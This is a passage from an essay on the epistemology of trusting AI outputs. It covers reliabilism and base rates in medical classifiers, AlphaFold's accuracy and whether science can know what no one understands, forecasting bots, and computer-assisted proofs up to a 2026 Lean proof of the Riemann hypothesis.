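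A reliabilist can avoid the contradiction by denying that someone who is justified in believing each claim is also justified in believing all of them at once. If a program is right 98 percent of the time, it makes sense to believe each of a thousand verdicts while expecting about twenty of them to be false. But that doesn't explain why the ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) grants that reliable models may justify belief but denies that this always amounts to knowledge. He compares some reliable models to the evidence in a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right most of the time, but punishing the company on that evidence would be wrong because none of it concerns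 this crash. Similarly, if 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that almost never reports it will be right about 98 percent of the time, even if its outputs don't depend on anything about the patients.

The comparison works for that program but not for one that reads each patient's scan and would have given a different verdict had the scan shown a tumor. The verdict of such a program is evidence about this patient. Vandenburgh makes the difference more precise with a condition called safety, under which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. So the lottery objection counts against the claim that a high rate of correct verdicts gives knowledge, and much less against Goldman's claim about justification. It also shows that a single overall rate can fail to distinguish a program that detects a disease from one that ignores it.

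### Which cases fix the rate

Critics of reliabilism have long raised a related difficulty, the generality problem. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced this belief can be described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday. Each of these types of process has its own success rate, and the theory gives no obvious way to choose among them.

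The choice can make a large difference for a medical program. Suppose a program tests 10,000 people for a disease that one in a hundred of them has. Its sensitivity is 95 percent, so it flags 95 of every 100 people who are ill, and its specificity is 95 percent, so it clears 95 of every 100 who are healthy.

| Verdict | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share of verdicts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
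| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16.1% |
| Cleared | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 | 99.9% |
| All verdicts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 95.0% |

The program is right 95 percent of the time, but only about 16 percent of the people it flags are ill. Only 1 percent of the people tested are ill, so the 5 percent of healthy people it wrongly flags far outnumber the ill people it correctly flags. The chance that a flagged person is ill is (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 0.16. In a clinic where one patient in five was ill, about 83 percent of the people it flagged would be ill. A flagged patient who has heard only that the program is "95 percent accurate" will probably be far too worried.

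James Beebe proposed a rule that gives a sensible answer when we ask whether a reliable process produced the patient's belief that he is ill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one starts with the broadest description of the information processing and keeps dividing the cases for as long as a division makes a statistical difference. Positive and negative verdicts differ in reliability, so they belong in separate classes, but the day of the week presumably makes no difference. Critics reply that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or divides so finely that "reliable" comes to mean nothing more than "true".

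Other reliabilists appeal to how people ordinarily describe the way someone formed a belief. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and his subjects largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. That agreement may help with Smith and the maple, but it helps much less with AI. The natural description there is "the AI told me", which applies both to questions a system nearly always gets right and to questions it nearly always gets wrong.

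Juan Comesaña answers that everyone has this problem, since internalists must also say exactly what a belief rests on. That seems right, because an internalist who cites a system's record as her reason still has to decide which record to use. Usually the most she can do is find the narrowest class of cases that resembles her own and has enough results to estimate how often the system is right.

### Conditions that nobody tested

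A program's past cases may also differ from its next one in a way that nobody has noticed. Vandenburgh gives an example, modelled on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which a hospital trains a program to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The images of infected patients come from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The program does extremely well in tests, partly because it has learned to recognize differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It does worse in a new hospital that positions patients differently.

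IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had a similar problem. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States (though some of the claims for it were exaggerated), but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Human experts have such lapses too. Horsey describes a group of birdwatchers, none of whom recognized the outline of a distant wading bird. It turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

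Reliabilists can reply that a record justifies belief only under conditions like those that produced it, and that users should keep checking whether those conditions still hold, as Smart and colleagues recommend. But users have to know which conditions matter. When opacity keeps them from knowing this, no amount of past success can make up for it. The birdwatchers knew that a bird's shape was important and only needed a closer look. A hospital that starts positioning its patients differently has no reason to suspect that this could affect a diagnosis unless somebody has found out what the program responds to.

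DeGrave and colleagues did find out, at least in part, by using methods for interpreting the model to construct images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients. The model did worse on these images. But showing that a model uses an irrelevant feature doesn't prove that it will make mistakes. Vandenburgh gives a simple counterexample. A model has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1, and calculates z = x + 0.3xy. It reports that x is 1 whenever z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0, and if x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3. So the model is always right, even though it uses y.

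He also thinks a model has to handle the situations that are likely where people actually use it, not every conceivable trick. Someone could fool a zoo visitor by painting a mule to look like a zebra, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know a zebra when they see one. Similarly, if a program mistakes SARS for Covid, the flaw does no harm where there is no SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses would not count as knowledge, because each could easily have been wrong.

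### Neither instrument nor expert

The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that trust in AI can't be justified by analogy with the trust scientists have long placed in their instruments or in one another. Vandenburgh, who cites him, gives similar reasons. People understand the computations that most scientific instruments carry out, but not those of machine learning models. Nor can anyone hold a model accountable for its conclusions, as they can a human expert.

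Trust in such models can still be justified, and Duede did not claim otherwise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they had good reason to, because they had seen it work. But the analogy between these models and instruments fails for untested cases. A physicist can predict that a mercury thermometer will fail below about −39 degrees Celsius, where mercury freezes, without having tested one at that temperature. For most neural networks, nobody can make that sort of prediction. People who trust them have to rely more on their record, so the difficulties about which cases it covers matter more.

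### The demand for reasons of one's own

For some internalists, even a perfect record would not be enough. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that only reflective justification produces knowledge, which requires the knower to have access to good reasons for the belief. On this view, language models reliably pass on information that people have already established, but do not reflectively grasp why it is true. People who accept such information without trying to understand it end up with correct beliefs that are less well justified. If many people did this, Hila argues, they would produce less reflective knowledge and be less able to judge claims responsibly at work and as citizens.

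The standard is less strict than it first appears, because Hila allows people who do not understand the grounds for a claim to assess the reliability of its source instead, provided they do so consistently. Someone does roughly this when she asks what the source's record is, which cases it covers and whether conditions have changed. She is also in much the same position as Hardwig's layman, who has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim.

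AI systems probably also do more than pass on what people have established. A correct forecast of next month's election can't be old information, because the election hasn't happened. But even a reliabilist has some reason to worry about relying on these systems on a large scale. A system has a record only because somebody found out the right answers by other means. If radiologists stopped reading scans themselves, it would become harder to tell whether the program that replaced them was still accurate.

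### Who relies on the system, and for what

Schmidt and Blatt accept computational reliabilism in general but think that Durán and Formanek attached reliability to the wrong thing. A computation doesn't produce a belief until a person has read and interpreted the result, so the process that has to be reliable includes the person. They describe a rescue robot that helps the police deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. It labels objects in its camera images with text such as "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while one of the robot's developers, who knows its limits, will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this may believe that a contaminated laboratory is safe.

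If they are right, testing a system without its users doesn't settle whether anyone's belief is justified. Someone would have to test the system and its users together, and Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do this. Durán has since acknowledged that the process includes the setting in which people use the algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.

Their other criticism is that Durán and Formanek never say how high the rate must be. Schmidt and Blatt argue that it depends on what is at stake. In a common philosophical example, a man sees a long line at his bank on a Friday and remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. If little depends on his deposit, most people would say he knows he can come back tomorrow. If a delay would be disastrous, they are more inclined to say that he doesn't know and ought to check. Similarly, Priya may be entitled to believe her app when it identifies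 a hornbeam. The same record of reliability may not be enough when she wants to eat some leaves that could be either wild garlic or lily of the valley, which is poisonous.

Philosophers who reject this view think that the stakes affect what Priya should do, but not how well justified her belief is. Both sides would tell her not to eat the leaves. It seems clearer to keep the two questions apart, because otherwise getting hungry could be enough to make her stop knowing that the leaves are wild garlic. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make this distinction in medicine. They hold that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in trusting its result but not, by itself, in acting on it. Even if the diagnosis is correct, for example, she may not know which treatment the patient would want.

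### Claims that events settle

All of this assumes that someone can find out how often a system is right. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, a driver named Roxanne tries to find this out about her fuel gauge using only the gauge itself. Each time she looks at it, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge reads, and then that the gauge was accurate on this occasion. After a month she has a perfect record for the gauge, but it is worthless because her method could never have shown the gauge to be wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in discussing the replies to Vogel. People who test a chatbot by asking it whether its last answer was correct are doing something similar.

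A proper test needs a source of answers that doesn't depend on the system. Chicken farmers can check whether chicks were sexed correctly by looking at the feathers the birds grow later. Forecasting also has such a source, because a program gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and then it either happens or doesn't. Nobody has to understand the program to score it, and it can't have learned the outcome from its training data if the event was still in the future.

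The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The teams finished in a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, as Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

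On questions like these, then, someone who relies on the bots is relying on about as good a record as someone who relies on the professionals, even if she can't follow how the bots reach their numbers. But the record is for the bots as a team, and any one of them may do worse. It also covers only questions that were settled soon enough to score, so it is weak evidence for a bot's estimate of the chance of a war in the 2040s, even if that estimate is excellent.

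The record may also be out of date. The gap between the two teams was about as small in the spring of 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. The philosopher Matthew Frise has raised this as a general problem for reliabilists, since weather forecasts, for instance, are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, and the theory doesn't specify which years count. For AI systems even a single year can be too long, and anyone who judged the bots of summer 2026 by their predecessors' results would have badly underrated them.

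An unsure forecaster can give a probability near 50 percent, and a system that answers factual questions can decline to answer. Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can evidently rank near the top for general ability and still be poor at recognizing what it doesn't know.

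How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer can matter as much to the user as how many answers it knows. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, both would score 60 percent on an ordinary test. But suppose one guesses wrong on 59 percent of the other 40 questions, giving about 24 wrong answers, and the other on only 4 percent, giving about two. A person who believed every answer would be right about 72 percent of the time with the first model and about 97 percent of the time with the second.

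## Whether science can know what no scientist understands

Events eventually settle forecasts, but nobody will ever check most of the claims in the AlphaFold database. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, and the database covers over 200 million of them. In 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of structures found by experiment, had about 170,000. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and biologists routinely rely on its predictions. Yet no one can say in any detail how the network gets from a particular protein's makeup to its shape. If the predictions are knowledge, science seems to know things without any scientist understanding how they were worked out.

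### What AlphaFold predicts and how often it is wrong

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what it does in the body depends largely on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply. To find the shape, they often have to grow the protein into a crystal and work out where its atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. This can take years for a single protein, as Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* points out.

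AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape directly from the order of its amino acids. Its developers trained it on proteins whose shapes were already known, adjusting its parameters until its outputs matched those shapes. It also uses related proteins in other species, because two places in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The LDDT, or "local distance difference test", compares the distances between neighboring atoms in a prediction with those in the experimental structure. The "p" stands for "predicted", because the score is the network's estimate of how well its prediction would score on that test. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, and those from 70 to 90 as moderate to high.

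*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental results. Distances are in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter, and two carbon atoms joined by a single bond are about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error in position | Share of positions off by more than 2 Å |
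|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: one protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence scores are informative, since its errors grow as confidence falls. But even among the amino acids that AlphaFold was most confident about, one in ten was off by more than the length of a carbon bond. Two experiments on the same protein also disagree a little, because proteins move and adapt to their surroundings, but AlphaFold's errors were about twice as large as those differences.

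The side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work, had similar problems. For 102 of the proteins, Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with maps of electron density calculated from X-ray data without using the structures other scientists had deposited. Even after the researchers excluded the parts of each protein with scores below 70, about 7 percent of the side chains clearly contradicted the maps. The comparable figure for two crystals of the same protein was 2 percent. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that scientists had thought worth naming in their papers, getting 53 of 733 wrong.

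Results for human proteins may well be worse. In this sample 86 percent of the amino acids had scores above 90, but in human proteins only 36 percent do. (Many of the low-scoring stretches probably have no fixed shape, so an experiment often wouldn't reveal one either.)

The wrong predictions also look plausible. Only 0.2 percent of AlphaFold's side chains were in positions that chemists would find unusual, compared with 1.5 percent in the experimental structures. Someone judging by plausibility would have preferred AlphaFold's predictions to the experimental structures.

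Some errors are due to things that AlphaFold had no information about. In one crystal, two copies of a protein had swapped parts, but AlphaFold had only a single chain and predicted that it would fold compactly by itself. The version in this study also ignored small molecules that bind to proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include them. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) also argue that biology still needs experiments.

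### Three claims that can't all be true

Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, takes a bolder view of the predictions. She considers three claims, each of which seems reasonable by itself:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested is scientific knowledge only if it follows, in an appropriate way, from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
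3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, that is, out of reach of every human being.

These claims conflict because researchers test very few of AlphaFold's predictions and nobody knows a general principle of protein folding from which the predictions follow. If the untested predictions are scientific knowledge, the second claim implies that the principle behind them is too. But that principle could only be inside the network, where no one can read it, so the third claim rules it out as scientific knowledge.

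Zakharova bases her argument that AlphaFold produces knowledge on how scientists use its predictions. Drug researchers design molecules to fit a structure from the database, then test the molecules in the laboratory without checking the structure itself. She also argues that scientists often accept predictions before anyone has confirmed them. In 1846, for example, astronomers inferred the existence of another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, then found Neptune where they expected it.

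Neptune is a risky example. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the people who predicted it, later used much the same reasoning to predict a planet called Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's orbit, and Vulcan doesn't exist. Perhaps Neptune, too, was only a very good hypothesis until somebody saw it.

Zakharova also suggests that AlphaFold may confirm its predictions internally, because it revises each structure over many steps, and that these steps might even count as experiments. This is hard to accept because the steps have the same flaw as Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge. Each step works on the network's earlier output, and none involves the protein itself.

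Her case for the second claim is stronger. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. Decades before the first picture of a black hole in 2019, physicists could know that black holes existed because general relativity, a well-confirmed theory, implied them. But even if a guru had a good record of predicting which discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize, nobody would call the guru's next prediction scientific knowledge. Zakharova thinks knowing a success rate helps no more than knowing the odds in a lottery, but that comparison fails for AlphaFold, as it did for the program that reads each patient's scan.

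On the third claim, she asks the reader to imagine a black box that falls from the sky. It would be absurd to add the information in it to scientific knowledge if nobody could ever get at it, but she still rejects the claim.

### Bird's account of social knowledge

Zakharova's reason for rejecting it comes from the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science can know things no scientist knows. Bird imagines a Dr. N., who publishes a result in a reputable journal. After she dies, everyone forgets it. He thinks science still knows the result, because any scientist could look it up. He also imagines a reclusive Dr. Q., who makes a discovery but dies without showing it to anyone, so science never knew it, even though she did. Dr. N.'s paper is like an entry in the logbook of Ana's car club that nobody has read lately.

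Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote the three conditions that Bird set in 2010 for a group to be capable of this sort of knowledge. In simpler words:

1. The group characteristically produces statements that something is so.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements true, or at least more likely to be true. Peer review is an example.
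3. The statements feed into what the group does or into its further inquiries.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who opposes the account, adds two requirements when she reconstructs it. What the group knows must be true and accessible to the members who need it. Povich accepts both additions in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, but Hiller and Randall argue that accessibility isn't necessary.

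Lackey's main objection rests on the principle that if someone knows something, it should be rational for her to act on it. If the scientific community approved a drug whose safety depended on Dr. N.'s forgotten result, it would only be luck if the drug turned out to be safe. Lackey concludes that the community doesn't know the result. Povich replies that the community in this story isn't acting on the result, since the paper plays no part in the decision. He describes a different case, in which a reliable automated system finds the paper, checks its statistics and passes the result to a second system, which recommends the drug. Someone then clicks "approve". Here the result does guide the decision, although nobody is aware of the result.

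Reviewers of Bird's 2022 book *Knowing Science* are divided on whether a group can know something that none of its members knows. Ross, in a review also titled *Knowing Science*, finds it convincing that science, not scientists, accumulates knowledge. Another review, *Knowing Science, by Alexander Bird*, gives counterarguments to the idea of such group knowledge.

AlphaFold's individual predictions fit Bird's account fairly well. Each is a claim that a protein has a certain shape. Training against known structures, confidence scores and published comparisons with experiments help separate true predictions from false ones. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that AlphaFold can contribute to scientific knowledge because its users screen for errors and its developers built theoretical constraints into its training. Researchers use the predictions, and because anyone can download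 them, they also meet the requirement that Lackey added. On this view, it doesn't much matter that no one understands how AlphaFold arrived at them. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to the claim that scientists who rely on an opaque system need to trust someone who understands it.

But Bird's conditions describe a whole community, and science meets them even though it publishes plenty of results that turn out to be false. Meeting them therefore doesn't show that science knows any particular structure. Whether it does depends on how good the checks are for that specific claim. The checks are quite good for the overall course of a backbone with high scores, but much weaker for the exact position of a side chain in the pocket where a drug is supposed to bind.

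The principle that the network supposedly contains fits the account badly. No one has ever stated it, so it probably doesn't count as a statement. The checks test only the predictions, and a mistaken principle can yield many correct predictions, as Ptolemy's astronomy did for centuries. People also can't look the principle up, as they could Dr. N.'s paper.

Zakharova replies that human access matters only because humans have done most of the science so far. On her more radical version of Bird's view, something is knowledge because of the part it plays in science, and she thinks the principle plays a part because it determines which structures researchers pursue. This reply seems to count too many things as knowledge. The float in a fuel gauge determines whether Ana stops for fuel, but that doesn't mean her club knows how the float works.

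### Whether the network contains a principle of folding

The discussion so far depends on the network containing such a principle. Zakharova wants to keep both of her first two claims, and she writes that the only way to do so is to hold that AlphaFold "has implicitly grasped something like a theory or principle of protein folding". She grants this for the sake of argument. She leaves open whether the network instead relies on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold, which she says is a question for a separate investigation.

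There is some reason to believe her assumption. The order of the amino acids is thought to contain the information that fixes a protein's shape, so there is presumably something for a network to learn. AlphaFold also does more than recall shapes it has seen. Crystallographers usually need a model that closely resembles a protein before they can interpret its X-ray data, and according to *AlphaFold two years on*, its predictions have served this purpose for proteins with entirely new shapes and for proteins that people had designed from scratch. A protein designed from scratch has no evolutionary relatives, so AlphaFold can't have relied on how they changed over time. (Designers do tend to choose unusually stable shapes, which are probably easier to predict.)

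On the other hand, AlphaFold had learned at most part of a principle of folding. For most natural proteins, its method depends on information about the protein's relatives, which a real protein does not use when it folds. AlphaFold could therefore predict a shape without having learned what causes it. It also predicts the finished shape and not the path by which the chain reaches it, so it could be accurate without having learned much about how folding happens. And the shape of a real protein depends partly on its surroundings, which the version that Terwilliger and colleagues tested did not take into account.

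If AlphaFold has only learned useful shortcuts, Zakharova's solution fails by her own standard. There would be no principle for science to know, and by her second claim, AlphaFold's untested predictions wouldn't be knowledge.

Zakharova considers how a skeptic could respond without the assumption. The skeptic could relax the second claim, so that an untested prediction can be knowledge if it either follows from known principles or comes from enough data by methods that are good at filtering out falsehoods. This still excludes the guru. Zakharova objects that the change adds nothing beyond AlphaFold's reliability, which everyone already grants, and leaves it strange that known predictions should rest on an unknown principle.

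This may not be so strange. Babylonian astronomers found that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years, and they used it to predict eclipses without knowing what caused them. If a well-tested pattern like this is enough to support a prediction, then perhaps AlphaFold's tested accuracy at each level of confidence is enough too. Relaxing the second claim seems better than crediting science with a theory that nobody can state and that may not exist. It also lets the third claim stand, because the predictions and the evidence for their reliability are both open to inspection.

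### Whether the predictions are only hypotheses

Other philosophers avoid the conflict by denying that AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge. Philosophers of science have long separated the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the *context of justification*, in which they support them with evidence. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and the dream's unreliability doesn't count against the idea if her experiments support it. Duede argued in 2023 that opacity is similarly harmless when a network's outputs only guide discovery and scientists justify the result by other means.

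In 2021, for example, mathematicians suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected. Together with DeepMind researchers, they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was about 78 percent accurate, which persuaded them that there was a connection. They measured which geometric properties affected the prediction most and guessed a formula. They then found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't mention the network, so doubts about the network aren't a reason to doubt the theorem.

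Researchers often use AlphaFold's predictions this way too. When crystallographers use one to interpret their X-ray data, they also test it, since a bad prediction won't fit the data. But Duede's argument doesn't cover researchers who take a structure from the database and never check it. They are treating the prediction as a finding, and Duede accepts that opacity is a problem in that case.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks opaque outputs can sometimes also help with justification. Scientists already use speculations this way when they connect separate pieces of evidence. For instance, a predicted structure that brings opposite ends of a chain together might explain why a mutation at either end causes the same disease. That would count somewhat in favor of the prediction, whatever produced it.

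Ratti (2020) argues in *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?* that scientists have to evaluate a model's outputs by the theory of their own science. Zakharova reads him as saying that the outputs form a space of plausible hypotheses. She objects that the goal of the protein problem was to determine the structures of individual proteins, so a predicted structure is a candidate answer rather than a step towards one. She also thinks that calling predicted structures hypotheses makes no difference if scientists use them exactly as they use experimental ones.

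But scientists shouldn't treat predicted and experimental structures in exactly the same way, and careful scientists don't. If a prediction conflicts with good X-ray data, they drop the prediction, but if two good experiments conflict, they have to find out what went wrong, or whether the protein really takes both shapes. How far they can rely on a prediction also depends on what they use it for. Terwilliger and colleagues note that a typical error of 1.1 Å may hardly affect a comparison of distantly related proteins, whose structures differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. The same error could ruin a study of how a drug binds. So a biologist may reasonably say that she knows a protein's general shape from AlphaFold, while the position of one side chain remains a hypothesis she has to test.

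### Whether a model that nobody understands can explain anything

Knowing a protein's shape is also different from understanding why it has that shape. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that an opaque network can still help scientists understand why. She says the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, and that being unable to see inside the model matters much less.

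Her main illustration is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Coins of two types lie on a checkerboard, with some squares left empty. If fewer than 30 percent of a coin's neighbors are of its own type, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needed a majority of its own type around it. Anyone can understand this model completely. But when Schelling introduced it, it showed only how segregation *could* arise, since nobody had evidence that real families moved because of such preferences. Studies provided some evidence many years later.

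Sullivan also points out that nobody has to know how a computer carries out the steps of Schelling's model, which explains just as much in any programming language. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes how Sullivan extends this to machine learning. Until scientists reduce the link uncertainty, a machine learning model likewise offers only a possible explanation.

She seems right that transparency isn't enough for understanding, but opacity may matter more than she thinks. Sociologists knew the rule in Schelling's model, so they knew to look for evidence by asking families about their preferences. Nobody knows AlphaFold's rule. An experiment can show that a predicted shape is correct, but it can't show that proteins fold according to that rule until someone finds out what the rule is.

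How much it matters that no one can follow an AI system's reasoning depends on what a scientist wants to understand. Suppose a mutation disables a protein, and AlphaFold's predicted structure places the altered amino acid where two parts of the protein meet. If an experiment confirms this, a biologist can understand why the mutation does harm without knowing anything about the network. But she may still not know why the protein folds so that those two parts meet.

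## Machine-checked proofs that nobody has read

A biologist who doubts one of AlphaFold's structures can test it by experiment. Experiments rarely settle a general claim in mathematics, so mathematicians have wanted proofs they can read. A famous exception is the proof of the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colors are enough to color any map on a flat surface so that no two regions sharing a border have the same color.

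Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth color, and considered the smallest of these. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it couldn't contain any. For each arrangement, they replaced the map with a slightly smaller one, which must need no more than four colors because the original was the smallest that needed five. They showed that any four-coloring of the smaller map leads to a four-coloring of the original. So no map needs a fifth color. Ruling out all the arrangements involved far too many cases for anyone to go through by hand, and took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

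### Whether computers make mathematics empirical

Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if its justification doesn't depend on observation or experiment. Someone can know a priori that 7 is a prime number, but has to look outside to know that it is raining. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody knows the four-color theorem a priori. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A proof gives a priori knowledge of a theorem only if mathematicians can survey it, meaning that they can go through it from beginning to end.
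2. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof, because a machine did a large part of it.
3. Mathematicians fill the gap by believing that the machine worked correctly, and their evidence for this is empirical.
4. So their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

Tymoczko still thought mathematicians were right to accept the theorem, but he believed they had changed what they meant by a proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon among them and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer was the same kind of step, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

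The demand that people be able to survey a proof goes back to Wittgenstein. According to Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Wittgenstein meant that people had to be able to recognize and reproduce a proof, not that it had to be short or easy. People could rerun Appel and Haken's program, but they could not read through its cases as mathematicians read an ordinary proof.

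In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge replied that someone can rely on a computer and still know a theorem a priori. A mathematician working through a long proof has to remember the earlier steps. Her memory could fail, but few people would count facts about her memory as part of her evidence for the theorem, since memory only makes the earlier steps available to her. Burge thought seeing a result on a screen could play a similar role. On his externalist view, a person may be *entitled* to rely on the source, even if she can't say what entitles her, as long as she has no reason for doubt.

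Burge seems right that relying on something fallible doesn't make knowledge empirical, since otherwise almost no mathematics would be a priori. His reply applies less well when people test the computer before they believe it. A mathematician who accepts a result only after three different machines have produced it has empirical grounds for it, even if she would have been entitled to believe it without them.

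Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey extended Burge's view to AI. They agree that Appel and Haken could know their theorem a priori, because their program only automated a kind of reasoning that people do themselves. Nobody can say the same of a neural network, because it is opaque, so its output alone doesn't give a priori knowledge that a theorem is true. But Duede and Davey argue that such knowledge is possible if the network is paired with a program that checks proofs the way people do, even if the network remains opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

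### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a proof of this kind settled the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

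This matters because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628. Mathematicians already knew that if the hypothesis was true, the formula's error at any large number x would be less than √x · log x / 8π. At a million, this limit is about 550.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude, and released on November 20. He published no paper, only code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. At 50 lines a page, it would fill 340,000 pages. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version,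 but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he thought it too unreadable to publish.

Alpöge sketched the idea in a four-page note. The argument adapts Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous hypothesis about curves using polynomials that vanish to a high order, as x³ does at zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

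A much shorter version followed on November 25. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Both versions also prove the corresponding hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

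### Four questions about a proof in Lean

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to judge such a release eight days before it appeared. He was writing about 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had published in October, many of them with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, he asks four questions, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts briefly:

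1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step?

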